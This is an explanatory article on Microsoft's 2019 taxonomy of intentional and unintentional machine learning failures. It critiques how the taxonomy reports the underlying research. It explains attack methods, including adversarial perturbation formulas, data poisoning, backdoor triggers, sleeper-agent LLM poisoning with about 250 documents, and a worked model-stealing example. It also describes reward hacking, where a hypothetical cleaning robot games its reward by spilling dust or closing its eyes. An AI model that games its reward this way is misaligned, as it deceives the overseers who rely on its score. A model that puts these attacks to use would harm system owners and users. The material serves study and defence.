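# Microsoft's 2019 taxonomy of intentional and unintentional machine learning failures

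## What Microsoft published in 2019

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, by Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), lists seventeen ways in which machine learning systems fail. Eleven are attacks, in which somebody tries to make a system misbehave or to get information out of it. The other six are accidents, in which a system produces an unsafe result without being attacked. The list is meant for software developers and security staff, as well as lawyers and policy makers.

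Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and Jeffrey Snover worked at Microsoft, and David O'Brien, Kendra Albert and Salome Viljoen worked at Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society. They had a first version of the taxonomy in 2018 and revised it after consulting teams across Microsoft, 23 outside partners, standards bodies and governments. They started the work partly because practitioners could not keep up with the research. By their count, researchers had published more than 200 papers in two years on adversarial attacks alone.

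The taxonomy has two versions, a paper on the preprint server arXiv and a page on Microsoft Learn, the company's documentation site. The page is dated November 2019, and *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cites it with the date 11 November. Microsoft announced the taxonomy on 6 December in *Solving the challenge of securing AI and machine learning systems* (2019), which presented it as the main document in a set of three.

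Both versions have the same seventeen entries, but the paper restarts its numbering for the unintentional failures, while the web page numbers everything from 1 to 17. The paper also has a column of commentary on whether each attacker is misusing the system, where the web page has only a yes or no. Some of this commentary is legal. The entry on tampering with a shared model, for instance, raises the questions of whether the site hosting the model has failed in a duty of care, whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main US anti-hacking statute) covers the tamperer, and whether a developer who unknowingly used the model is liable to customers.

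### Training, use and attack

A machine learning model gets its behaviour from data, where an ordinary program gets it from rules that a programmer wrote. Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, write the process in one line:

θ ← train(f, X, y, r)

Here f is the model to be trained, X the example inputs, y the correct answers to them, and r the randomness in the procedure, such as random starting values. The result, θ, is the set of parameters, the numbers that determine what the trained model does with an input. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), call this procedure the training stage and the model's later use on new inputs the deployment stage.

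An adversary, meaning a person or group that deliberately tries to make the system misbehave or give up information, can interfere during training or afterwards. Someone who adds to or alters X and y, or tampers with the training procedure, corrupts the resulting θ. Corrupting the data in this way is called poisoning. An adversary who acts after training leaves θ unchanged and works through the inputs. *Security Matters* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018) defines the usual aim as finding, for an input x and a classifier F, an x′ close to x such that F(x′) ≠ F(x). Such an x′ is called an adversarial example. Other adversaries query the model to learn about its training data or its workings, rather than to cause a wrong answer.

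According to Li and colleagues, an adversary differs from bad luck because it breaks the assumption, normally made in machine learning, that training examples and later inputs come from the same stable process. A spammer, for example, chooses messages to get past the filter. Performance on average inputs is then a poor guide, and the defender has to consider the worst case.

Two of the six accidents concern reinforcement learning specifically. In this kind of training, an agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, rather than being given correct answers to copy. It learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a fictional robot that cleans an office. The office is the environment, and the reward might depend on how free of mess it is. Anything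 else the designer cares about, such as the furniture, affects what the robot learns only if the designer includes it in the reward.

Security researchers also sort attacks by how much the adversary knows. Siva Kumar and colleagues define a black-box attacker as one who has no direct access to the training data, the algorithm or the source code, and can only send queries and observe the responses. Their white-box category is broad, since it covers any attacker who either knows the algorithm or has the model's source code. Chakraborty and colleagues reserve the term for an attacker with total knowledge, including the trained parameters, and Vassilev and colleagues put partial knowledge in an intermediate grey-box class. An attack classed as white-box in the Microsoft document may therefore be considerably easier to mount than a specialist would expect from the term.

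The "CIA triad" consists of confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three properties that computer security traditionally protects. As Siva Kumar and colleagues use the terms, confidentiality means that only authorised parties can access the system's data, algorithm and model, integrity means that only authorised parties can modify the system, and availability means that authorised parties can access it. OpenSSF's *CIA Triad* gives similar general definitions, though they concern information more than systems.

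Microsoft's taxonomy classifies submitting one's own doctored image to a classifier as an integrity failure. The label is awkward because the attacker has modified nothing in the classifier. Vassilev and colleagues later defined an integrity violation as interference that forces a system to perform against its intended objectives and produce the predictions the adversary wants, which fits this attack much better.

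### The two definitions

Siva Kumar and colleagues define an intentional failure as one that an active adversary causes by trying to subvert the system for her own goals. They name three such goals: getting a wrong classification, inferring private training data, or stealing the underlying algorithm. "Intentional" refers to the adversary's intent, not the developers'.

An unintentional failure has no adversary. The body of the text describes its result as "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome", while the abstract of the arXiv paper calls the outcome "inherently unsafe" and does not mention correctness.

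The two wordings cover slightly different failures. Amodei and colleagues distinguish cases where the designer specified the wrong objective, so that even perfect learning would lead to harm, from cases where the objective was right but the system decided badly because of insufficient data or an inadequate model. "Formally correct" fits the first kind, since a robot that finds an unwanted trick for earning reward has still earned the reward. It hardly fits an image classifier that gives the wrong answer in fog, unless "correct" only means that the code ran as written. Since the list includes failures like the classifier's, the abstract's wording fits the six entries better, though "inherently" is an odd word for a failure that a realistic test would have caught.

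### How the list is laid out

Each half has a short summary table and a longer table of details. The entries and fields below are those of the web page.

| | Intentional failures (11) | Unintentional failures (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 1 perturbation (altering a query to change the answer); 2 poisoning (corrupting what the model learns from); 3 model inversion (recovering private features used in the model); 4 membership inference (finding out whether a record was in the training data); 5 model stealing (copying a model by querying it); 6 reprogramming (turning a model to a task its creator did not intend); 7 physical adversarial examples (objects made to fool a model); 8 malicious provider (recovering a customer's training data); 9 supply chain (tampering with a model that others download); 10 backdoor (hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off); 11 software dependencies (ordinary bugs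 in surrounding code) | 12 reward hacking (scoring well by unwanted means); 13 side effects (disruption on the way to a goal); 14 distributional shifts (conditions unlike those the system knows); 15 natural adversarial examples (unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong); 16 common corruption (noise, tilt, fog and the like); 17 incomplete testing (no trial in realistic conditions) |
| Fields in both halves | Description; type of compromise; example from the literature | Description; type of compromise; example from the literature |
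| Values under "type of compromise" | Confidentiality, integrity, availability or a combination | "Safety of the system" in every row |
| Fields for attacks only | Black-box or white-box; whether the attack violates traditional notions of access or authorisation | None |

The taxonomy classifies attacks in more detail than accidents. All six accidents have the same value for "type of compromise", so that field doesn't distinguish them. There is no field for what the designers got wrong or how much harm followed.

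The extra fields for the attacks are also filled in unevenly. The taxonomy promises a black-box or white-box label for each attack, but on the web page the labels appear only beside the examples for entries 1 to 4. It describes one form of poisoning as an attempt to make the system unavailable, but classifies poisoning under integrity alone.

The access and authorisation column shows whether an attack involves unauthorised access. The answer is no for entries 1 to 7 and yes for entries 8 to 11. In most of the entries marked no, the attacker only sends the system inputs of a kind it accepts from anybody. This may be the most useful column for lawyers, because anti-hacking law has traditionally depended on unauthorised access, and under the taxonomy seven of the attacks involve none.

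Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020) objected to that reading, using the first example under entry 1, in which an attacker adds noise to an X-ray so that the model's verdict changes from normal to abnormal. The taxonomy lists this attack as needing no special privileges. But an attacker who has altered a hospital's X-ray still has to put it back, which takes permission to write to the store of clinical images. Tampering with the file is also a misuse in the most traditional sense. The blogger asked for either a diagram of the system with the attacker's position marked or a precise definition of "misuse". The objection is a good one for hospital records but much weaker for a public service that classifies any picture a stranger uploads. The right answer in this column therefore depends on the deployment as well as the type of attack, which a single yes or no per entry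 cannot record.

### Purpose and sources

"Failure Modes in Machine Learning" describes three needs. Developers, incident responders, lawyers and policy makers lacked a common language for discussing machine learning failures. Engineers needed a base they could build into their existing development and security practices, and the taxonomy was meant to lead to "tangible engineering outcomes" as well as serve as an educational tool. Lawyers and policy makers needed a vocabulary for describing attacks and working out how to regulate the harms.

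The taxonomy prescribes no defences, on the grounds that they depend on the scenario and the system's architecture. Instead, it refers engineers to its two companion documents. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) is a guide for security design reviews. Threat modelling is the practice of working out in advance who might attack a system, where and how. The guide gives countermeasures and severity ratings for individual attacks. The other companion, also by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), is a supplement to Microsoft's bug bar, the table that its security staff use to decide which reported flaws count as security bugs and how serious they are. The supplement covers only malicious behaviour. For lawyers and policy makers, the taxonomy suggests using the categories to distinguish between causes of failure and to check where existing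 law falls short.

Siva Kumar and colleagues noted that others had already classified attacks and accidents separately, and offered to put both in one place. They did not claim to have discovered any of the seventeen failures. For attacks, they cited October 2018 surveys by Li and colleagues and by Chakraborty and colleagues. Chakraborty and colleagues sorted the main attacks into evasion (fooling a trained model with crafted inputs), poisoning, and exploratory attacks that extract knowledge. The Microsoft list has finer categories and also includes conventional software exploits such as buffer overflows, which Vassilev and colleagues later left to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies.

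For unintentional failures, Microsoft's taxonomy cites Amodei and colleagues and a 2018 post by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini. Amodei and colleagues define accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from a wrong objective, a careless learning process or other implementation errors, and they set out five research problems. Microsoft's list includes three of these: side effects, reward hacking and distributional shift. It quotes their example of a side effect word for word, a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box. It leaves out scalable oversight and safe exploration without explaining why. Scalable oversight concerns objectives that take too many resources to check often during training, and safe exploration concerns the harm an agent can do while trying things out. The other three unintentional failures on Microsoft's list draw on research into the robustness of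 image recognition by Justin Gilmer and colleagues and by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich.

Ortega and Maini sorted safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes specification as making a system behave as its designer intended, robustness as keeping it within safe limits in unfamiliar settings, and assurance as making it easy for human operators to analyse and understand. Of Microsoft's six unintentional failures, reward hacking and side effects are problems of specification, and distributional shift and common corruption are problems of robustness. None of the six obviously corresponds to assurance, though incomplete testing might.

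### A living document

"Failure Modes in Machine Learning" was presented as a living document that would evolve with the threats. In May 2026 the Microsoft Learn page still had the same seventeen entries and was dated November 2019. In April 2026 Microsoft's index of security engineering documentation listed the page as "Threat taxonomy", a label that fits the eleven attacks better than the six unintentional failures.

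Threats have evolved since Microsoft published its list. In 2025 Vassilev and colleagues devoted a separate part of their taxonomy to generative AI, including prompt injection, in which an adversary inserts instructions into the text that a language model reads. Microsoft's list has no entry for prompt injection. The bug bar page now refers readers to a separate Microsoft severity classification for AI vulnerabilities, so the company seems to have updated the guidance around the list but not the list itself.

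## The eleven intentional failures

An attacker can target a system's inputs, the model itself, the information the model holds or the ordinary software around it. The eleven attacks in Microsoft's taxonomy fit these four targets fairly well, though the taxonomy lists them in a different order. Siva Kumar and colleagues give at least one example of every attack, nearly all from published research, and these examples are the taxonomy's only evidence that the attacks work. The research is mostly sound, but the taxonomy's descriptions of it are less reliable. Several get details wrong, one reverses a result, and the example of membership inference isn't an attack.

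### Attacks on the inputs

In a perturbation attack (entry 1), the attacker produces an adversarial example by a method that resembles training with the aim reversed. A developer adjusts the parameters θ to make the loss J as small as possible, where the loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. The attacker leaves θ alone and adjusts the input to make the loss as large as possible:

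maximise J(θ, x + r, y) over r, subject to ‖r‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, y its correct label and r the change. The bound ε keeps the change small, usually too small for a person to notice. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer maximises the probability of that answer within the same kind of bound. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) states the problem this way.

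A common shortcut alters the image in a single step. For each pixel, the attacker works out whether raising or lowering its value would increase the loss J, then moves it by a small amount ε in that direction. The resulting perturbation is r = ε · sign(∇ₓJ). A photograph has so many pixels that these small changes can add up to a different answer from the model.

*Generalizability vs. Robustness* (Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues, 2018), which the taxonomy cites for its example of a doctored X-ray, used photographs of skin lesions and MRI scans of the brain. The taxonomy's word for the alteration, "noise", is also misleading, because the study compared adversarial changes with random noise and found that they had different effects. The noisy and adversarial images were matched to be about equally similar to the originals. MobileNet, a compact image classifier, labelled 80% of the unaltered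 skin photographs correctly, 65% of the noisy ones and 56% of the adversarial ones. DenseNet, a network that marks out regions of the brain, scored 0.86 out of 1 for overlap with the correct regions on clean scans, 0.85 on noisy ones and 0.67 on adversarial ones. The difference between the effects of noise and adversarial changes varied considerably from model to model.

Accuracy on clean images was a poor predictor of how well a classifier would withstand attack. The least accurate of the three skin classifiers, at 71%, lost only seven percentage points under attack, while MobileNet lost 24. The taxonomy's black-box label is correct because Paschali and colleagues made the altered images on separately trained models, then tested those images on the target. An attacker can therefore prepare the images on a substitute without access to the real system's internals.

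The taxonomy also covers text and speech. In machine translation, changing selected characters can suppress a chosen word in the output or remove it completely. For speech, Siva Kumar and colleagues write that researchers could replicate a waveform exactly and still get a totally different transcription, which can't be quite right, since an exact copy is the same input. In *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner report that they could make DeepSpeech, a speech recognition network, transcribe a waveform as any phrase they chose, even though it was over 99.9% similar to the original. They could also make the system transcribe speech as silence, which hides the speech from any software that reads the transcript.

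An attacker may want to cause many errors rather than one specific error. In their bug bar supplement, Marshall and colleagues describe an attacker who produces a flood of false alarms to overwhelm a monitoring system's staff, who cannot tell them from real ones.

#### Physical objects

Carefully computed changes to a digital image often stop working once someone prints the image and photographs it from another angle. Entry 7, physical adversarial examples, covers objects that fool a model anyway. Athalye and colleagues made such objects by changing what they optimised. Instead of maximising the probability of the wrong answer for one fixed image, they maximised its average over many simulated views, with varying angle, distance, lighting, camera noise and printing errors:

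maximise E[log P(y_target | t(x′))] over x′, with t drawn from the simulated views

They also penalised visible differences between the altered object and the original. They designed a colour pattern for a model turtle this way and had the turtle 3D-printed. In 100 photographs from various viewpoints, an image classifier labelled the turtle a rifle 82 times, gave another wrong answer 16 times and recognised a turtle twice. It labelled a similarly altered baseball an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs and identified it correctly in ten. The classifier recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time.

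Athalye and colleagues printed a turtle that a model classified as a rifle, but Siva Kumar and colleagues describe it in the taxonomy as a rifle classified as a turtle. The error matters for security because a weapon mistaken for a toy is a more obvious danger than a toy mistaken for a weapon. Athalye and colleagues picked "rifle" at random, and their method worked in simulation for 20 random target labels on each of ten objects, so a disguised rifle may well be possible, but they did not make one. The taxonomy's reference also credits the paper to Athalye and Ilya Sutskever, who was not an author. The mistake may come from the name of Andrew Ilyas, who was.

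The taxonomy's other physical example is a pair of glasses with a printed design that stops a face recognition system from identifying the wearer. Marshall and colleagues add the example of a self-driving car that runs a stop sign because somebody has shone light of a certain colour on the sign.

#### Reprogramming

In reprogramming (entry 6), the attacker repurposes somebody else's model for their own task. The example comes from *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018), in which Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein made six image classifiers count squares. They placed a small picture of one to ten white squares in the middle of a larger image and filled the border with a computed pattern. They then assigned the classifiers' first ten labels to the numbers one to ten, so that "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten. For each classifier, the same border pattern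 worked for every picture. On 100,000 test pictures, the classifiers' accuracy ranged from 97.6% to 99.99%.

The general form is

g(z) = h₂(f(h₁(z)))

where f is the victim's model, g the task the attacker wants done and z an input to that task. The function h₁ wraps z in the border, and h₂ translates the model's label into an answer. Elsayed and colleagues point out that this can't work on a purely linear model. There the border would add the same amount to a label's score whatever the picture contained, so it could push the model towards one answer but could not change how it processes the squares.

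The same six classifiers also read handwritten digits, with 95% to 98% accuracy on new examples. They did worse at sorting small colour photographs into ten categories (59% to 69%). Adversarial training, a standard defence that trains a model on adversarial examples, hardly reduced the success rate on digits.

Elsayed and colleagues attacked six classifiers that others had trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures. Siva Kumar and colleagues mistakenly call the victim "ImageNet, a system used to classify" images. The experiment also assumed that the attacker had access to each model's parameters, which the taxonomy's entry doesn't mention. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the attack could be used to steal computing power from public services, but they did not attack such a service. Marshall and colleagues apply the term more broadly, to outsiders who build a poorly protected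 face recognition service into a harmful app. Those outsiders abuse the service but don't reprogram it, since they still use it to recognise faces.

### Attacks on the model

Someone who poisons training data (entry 2) has to plan further ahead than someone who alters an input, because a bad training example has no effect until somebody trains a model on it. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, express this as one optimisation problem inside another:

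choose D_p to maximise W(D′, θ*)

where θ* minimises L(D ∪ D_p, θ)

The second line is the victim's ordinary training run, which finds the parameters θ* that best fit the honest data D and the attacker's points D_p, without distinguishing between them. In the first line, the attacker chooses the points that maximize the resulting model's error W on clean data D′. An attacker with one target in mind can measure W on that target alone. Finding the best points exactly is usually infeasible, so Jagielski and colleagues improved their points step by step, retraining the model as they went.

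They tested this on linear models, which predict a number from a weighted sum of the inputs. One dataset was used to predict patients' doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, from demographic details, genes and other medication. The right dose of warfarin varies widely between people, and the safe range is narrow. When poisoned points made up 8% of the training data, the predicted dose changed by 75.06% for half of the patients, which is the figure quoted in the taxonomy. At 20% poison, with one common type of linear model, the change was 139% for half of the patients and 359% for a tenth. Jagielski and colleagues sometimes describe these figures as averages, but their table lists quantiles, so 139% is better read as the minimum change for half of the patients.

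The taxonomy labels the warfarin attack black-box, which looks wrong. For their main attack, Jagielski and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the training data, the learning algorithm and even the trained parameters. They also tested a less informed attacker, who had to use a substitute dataset and who did at least as much damage on the warfarin data with the main method. But this attacker still knew the learning algorithm, which makes the attack white-box under the taxonomy's own definition. The integrity label also fits badly, since they studied only poisoning that spoils predictions indiscriminately, which they class as an attack on availability.

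Their study also includes a defence called TRIM, which repeatedly fits the model and sets aside the points that fit worst. It kept the error within 1% of an unpoisoned model's. Older statistical methods for handling outliers did badly, sometimes worse than no defence, because the poisoned points looked much like clean ones. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) returns to the warfarin task with only 2% poison. That still reduced the number of patients who would get an acceptable dose, but a refined version of TRIM undid much of the harm.

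An attacker has to get bad data into the training set. Marshall and colleagues imagine someone submitting legitimate antivirus software to a malware database so that a classifier learns to flag it, or breaking into a trusted website from which a company collects financial data. The taxonomy also lists Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its users' messages.

Percentages like 8% or 2% turned out to be a poor guide to risk for large language models. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest, so the poison made up a far smaller share of their data, yet the attack worked about as well. The behaviour was mild, with the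 models producing gibberish when a chosen phrase appeared. It remained unclear whether the same number would be enough for much larger models or more harmful behaviour. Even so, one person could write 250 documents and put them online, while nobody could realistically supply 8% of a modern training set.

#### Backdoors

A backdoor (entry 10) is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The taxonomy's example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which considers a customer who pays someone else to train a model and then checks its accuracy on test data that the trainer has never seen. A malicious trainer's model must pass this test and also give a different answer from an honestly trained model whenever an input contains the trigger.

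Both proved easy to meet. Gu and colleagues trained a detector of US traffic signs to classify stop signs with a yellow square on them as speed limit signs. On clean images the detector averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for one trained normally. It misread 90.3% of the stop signs with the square. They then photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note on it, and the detector classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. The customer's test could not have caught this, because no image in an ordinary test set contains the trigger.

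The taxonomy describes this study accurately. However, it lists backdoors as a threat to confidentiality as well as integrity, and the traffic sign detector leaked nothing. Work on finding backdoors continued in 2026. In November of that year, Microsoft published two posts on hidden behaviour in models, "Trained to betray" and "Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons". "Sleeper agent" is a common name for a language model with a backdoor.

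#### The supply chain

Most developers who use a large model download one that somebody else has trained and adapt it to their own task. A supply chain attack (entry 9) corrupts the model that they download. Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor would survive the adaptation. They took a backdoored detector of US signs and retrained its final layers to recognise Swedish signs. The new model classified 74.9% of clean images correctly, but only 61.6% of images with the trigger. A model without the backdoor, adapted in the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%. When the researchers amplified the part of the backdoored network that responds to the trigger, accuracy on triggered images fell to 45.1%, and accuracy on clean images also fell.

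Gu and colleagues also looked at how people obtained such models, using the Caffe Model Zoo, a popular collection that then listed 39 models. A developer can check a download by computing its hash, a short string that changes if anything in the file changes, and comparing it with the published one. They found 22 entries with no published hash. For another model, the published hash did not match the file, and nobody had mentioned the problem in the 24 comments on its page.

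Siva Kumar and colleagues report the hash mismatch as "indicating tampering". Gu and colleagues looked through the page's history and guessed that the model's author had updated the file and forgotten to update the hash. They argued that real tampering would probably go unnoticed, since nobody had noticed the mismatch. The taxonomy presents this finding about careless checking as evidence of an actual attack. It also describes an attacker adding "malicious code" to a popular model, but the attack that Gu and colleagues demonstrated changes only the numbers inside the model, so a scan for suspicious code would not find it.

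### Attacks on information

The taxonomy has four entries for attackers who want to learn something from a model. NIST's 2025 terminology, by Vassilev and colleagues, still includes close counterparts of three of them among its privacy attacks: data reconstruction, membership inference and model extraction. In the studies behind all three, the attackers exploited the precise confidence scores that online prediction services returned with their answers.

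#### Model inversion

Model inversion (entry 3) recovers private features from a model's outputs. In 2015 Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, used it to reconstruct faces. They trained face recognition models on photographs of 40 people. The attacker knows a person's name and can use the model, but has no picture. Starting from a blank image, the attacker keeps adjusting the pixels to reduce

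c(x) = 1 − f_name(x)

where f_name(x) is the model's confidence that the image x shows the named person. The result is an image that the model associates very strongly with that name, and it may look like the person.

Fredrikson and colleagues tested whether the reconstructed faces were recognizable by showing them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw one reconstruction and five photographs, and had to pick the matching person or answer that none matched. The taxonomy reports that workers could identify an individual with 95% accuracy, but that figure applies only to the simplest of three models and only to skilled workers, who had completed at least five of the tasks with at least 75% accuracy. Across all workers, 75% of the responses for that model were correct, compared with just under 20% for random guessing. The two more complex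 models produced much blurrier faces, though workers still did at least twice as well as chance.

The attack also depended heavily on access. An attacker who had a copy of the simplest model could reconstruct a face in 1.4 seconds. An attacker who can only send queries has to estimate the effect of each pixel by trial, which takes about two queries per pixel. At 70 milliseconds per query, one round of adjustment to a 10,304-pixel image takes about 24 minutes, and the complex models needed thousands of rounds. Fredrikson and colleagues estimated that one face would take 50 to 80 days with those models, compared with about a minute for the simplest model. They also found that, as a simple countermeasure, the service could round its confidence figures to the nearest 0.05, which stopped the query-only attack on the simplest model from producing a recognisable face.

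Siva Kumar and colleagues say the attack recovers "private training data", which overstates the result. A reconstructed face is a composite of what the model has learned about one person, and it may not match any photograph in the training set.

The paper version of the taxonomy quotes a second experiment from the same study at length. A news site had commissioned a survey about steak preferences and risk-taking, which also asked whether respondents had ever cheated on a partner. Fredrikson and colleagues used 332 of the responses to build a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. They tried to infer a person's answer about infidelity from their other answers. Using the number of training cases on each branch, which the hosting service published, they identified, with no false positives, people in the training data who had admitted to cheating. The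 attack was much less precise for people outside the training data, so taking part in the survey exposed respondents to a risk they would otherwise have avoided.

#### Membership inference

Membership inference (entry 4) requires a model to leak less information than inversion does. The attacker already has a complete record, such as a patient's file, and wants to know whether it was in the training data. The answer can be sensitive, because if a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, membership reveals the diagnosis.

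The attack works because models often treat familiar records differently from new ones. A model that has partly memorised its training data tends to be more confident about those examples. In its simplest form the attack is a test with a threshold τ:

guess "member" if p_y(x) > τ

where p_y(x) is the model's confidence in the correct label y for the record x. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, replaced the fixed threshold with a rule learned from examples. They trained several imitations of the target, which they called shadow models, on data of their own. Since they knew which records each imitation had seen, they could train a further model to tell the confidence patterns of members from those of non-members, and then apply it to the real target.

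"Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models" tested an attack that infers whether a record was in a model's training data. Google's and Amazon's cloud services had trained the target models on 10,000 shopping records. Half of the records tested were in the training data, so guessing would have been right half the time. For a typical class of shopper, 94% of the records that the attack identified as training data for the Google model were correctly identified. For the Amazon model in its default configuration, the figure was 74%. Models that did much better on their training data than on new data generally leaked more, though this gap was not the only cause of leakage.

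The taxonomy's example of membership inference is wrong. Siva Kumar and colleagues write that the researchers "were able to predict a patient's main procedure" from attributes such as age, gender and hospital, but the model under attack was built to make that prediction. Shokri and colleagues had trained it on Texas hospital records as a target for their attack, and it predicted the procedure correctly for 51% of new patients. The attack inferred which patients' records had been used to train the model. Its precision was above 70% for half of the 100 procedures and above 85% for more than 20. Marshall and colleagues copied the mistake into the bug bar supplement, where the example reads "prediction of surgical procedures based on age/gender/hospital". A security team that took the example literally could treat a working medical model as a privacy breach and miss the actual leak.

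#### Model stealing

In model stealing (entry 5), the attacker sends queries to a model and uses the answers to build a copy. For some models this takes only school algebra. A logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from d numerical inputs, has the form

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

The owner keeps d weights w and one constant β secret, which makes d + 1 unknowns. Rearranging the formula gives

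ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

so every query that returns a probability supplies one linear equation in those unknowns. As Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, point out, d + 1 random queries will almost certainly determine the whole model.

Take a made-up model with two inputs, whose secret values are w₁ = 2, w₂ = 0.5 and β = −1. Three queries are enough:

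| Query (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1.0 | β = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1.0 | w₁ = 1.0 + 1.0 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ = −0.5 + 1.0 = 0.5 |

The queries have to be different enough that each adds new information, since sending the same one three times would give the same equation three times. The service also has to report its probabilities precisely, because rounding them makes the solution less accurate.

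Decision trees don't reduce to equations like this. Tramèr and colleagues instead used the confidence figure to identify each path through the tree. They mapped the branches by changing one input value at a time and watching for the figure to change. On BigML, an online machine learning service, they used 1,150 queries over 631 seconds to copy a tree that classified people as good or bad credit risks. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. BigML's prices started between 10 cents and $5 per thousand queries, depending on the subscription, so the theft would have cost between 12 cents and $6.

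The taxonomy reports the 1,150 queries correctly but gives the time as "within 10 minutes", when the attack took about half a minute longer. Tramèr and colleagues stole models they had trained themselves, on public data and in their own accounts. Siva Kumar and colleagues write that they "emulated the underlying algorithm from Amazon, BigML", which sounds as if they had copied the companies' own technology. The experiment shows that a customer's model was not safe on these services, although the researchers did not steal any outside customer's model.

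An obvious defence is to return only the answer, without a confidence figure. Tramèr and colleagues found that they could still copy several types of model despite this defence, but they needed up to a hundred times as many queries. Their copies agreed with the originals on over 99% of possible inputs. A thief may just want to avoid paying for predictions, but a copy is also useful for other attacks. For example, someone who has stolen a spam filter can test messages against it in private until one gets through.

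#### The malicious provider

In entry 8, the attacker is the company that supplied the machine learning tools. The taxonomy summarizes the attack by saying that the provider "can query the model used by customer and recover customer's training data". This sounds like model inversion by an insider and omits the step that makes the attack work.

The entry's source is probably Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017), *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*. In their scenario, the provider writes the training code and the customer runs it on confidential data. The provider never sees the data or the training, but the code secretly stores information about the training examples in the finished model. The provider can later extract that information from the model's parameters or by querying the model. Song and colleagues showed this for images, faces and text. The models were as accurate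 as honestly trained ones, so a customer who checked only accuracy would find nothing wrong. Keeping the data on the customer's own machines does not protect it if the provider can access the finished model.

The source is only "probably" theirs because the web page's references are misnumbered. The numbers in its table of attacks are six lower than those in the bibliography, so a reader who looks up the X-ray study finds the general survey by Li and colleagues instead. The number for this entry should lead to item 18, but the bibliography skips from 17 to 19.

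### Attacks on the surrounding software

Entry 11, which would be familiar to any security engineer, covers attacks that exploit bugs in the ordinary software a machine learning system uses to read files, decode images and do arithmetic. A classic example is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold and overwrites whatever is next to it. An attacker who controls the excess data may be able to crash the program, change its results or take it over, so Siva Kumar and colleagues list confidentiality, integrity and availability for this entry.

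In the taxonomy's example, a corrupt image file exploits a bug in one of a recognition system's components and makes the system give the wrong answer. The effect looks like that of a perturbation attack, but the fault is not in the model. The model may have received garbled data, or the bug may have changed its answer afterwards. Retraining the model would not stop such an attack. The remedy is to fix the faulty component, as with any other program.

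The evidence for this entry is hard to trace. The web page gives no source for the example, and the footnote in the paper version leads to Ortega and Maini's post on AI safety. *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*, by Qixue Xiao and others, sounds like the right source but appears under supply chain attacks.

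## The six unintentional failures

Some of the accidents on Microsoft's list happen because a system does what its objective rewards, and others happen even though the objective doesn't reward what the system does. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) measures the difference with a set of small reinforcement learning tasks built at DeepMind, each on a grid of at most ten by ten cells. Every task has two scores. The agent learns from the first, the reward R. It never sees the second, R*, which measures what the researchers wanted. If R and R* differ, an agent can score very well on one and badly on the other, but if they are the same, an agent that behaves badly also loses reward.

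### Reward hacking

Siva Kumar and colleagues define reward hacking (entry 12) as a reinforcement learning system behaving in unintended ways because its stated reward differs from the one its designers had in mind. As their example, they link to a public spreadsheet of cases.

Suppose a designer gives a cleaning robot one point for every unit of dust it collects. The office contains 10 units, the robot picks up 2 units a minute, and it needs one minute to tip its bin back onto the floor. If the robot cleans the office once and stops, it earns 10 points in five minutes. If it keeps spilling the dust and collecting it again, it can make ten collections in an hour, with nine spills in between, and earn 100 points. The second strategy earns ten times the reward, even though it leaves the floor dirty for most of the hour.

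The designer could subtract one point for every unit spilled. The second robot would then lose 90 points for its nine spills and also end up with 10, so it would gain nothing by spilling. But this only works if the designer has thought of spilling. Amodei and colleagues describe other tricks the same robot could use. If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If the designer rewards it for using bleach, because bleach use normally goes along with cleaning, it can pour the bleach down the drain.

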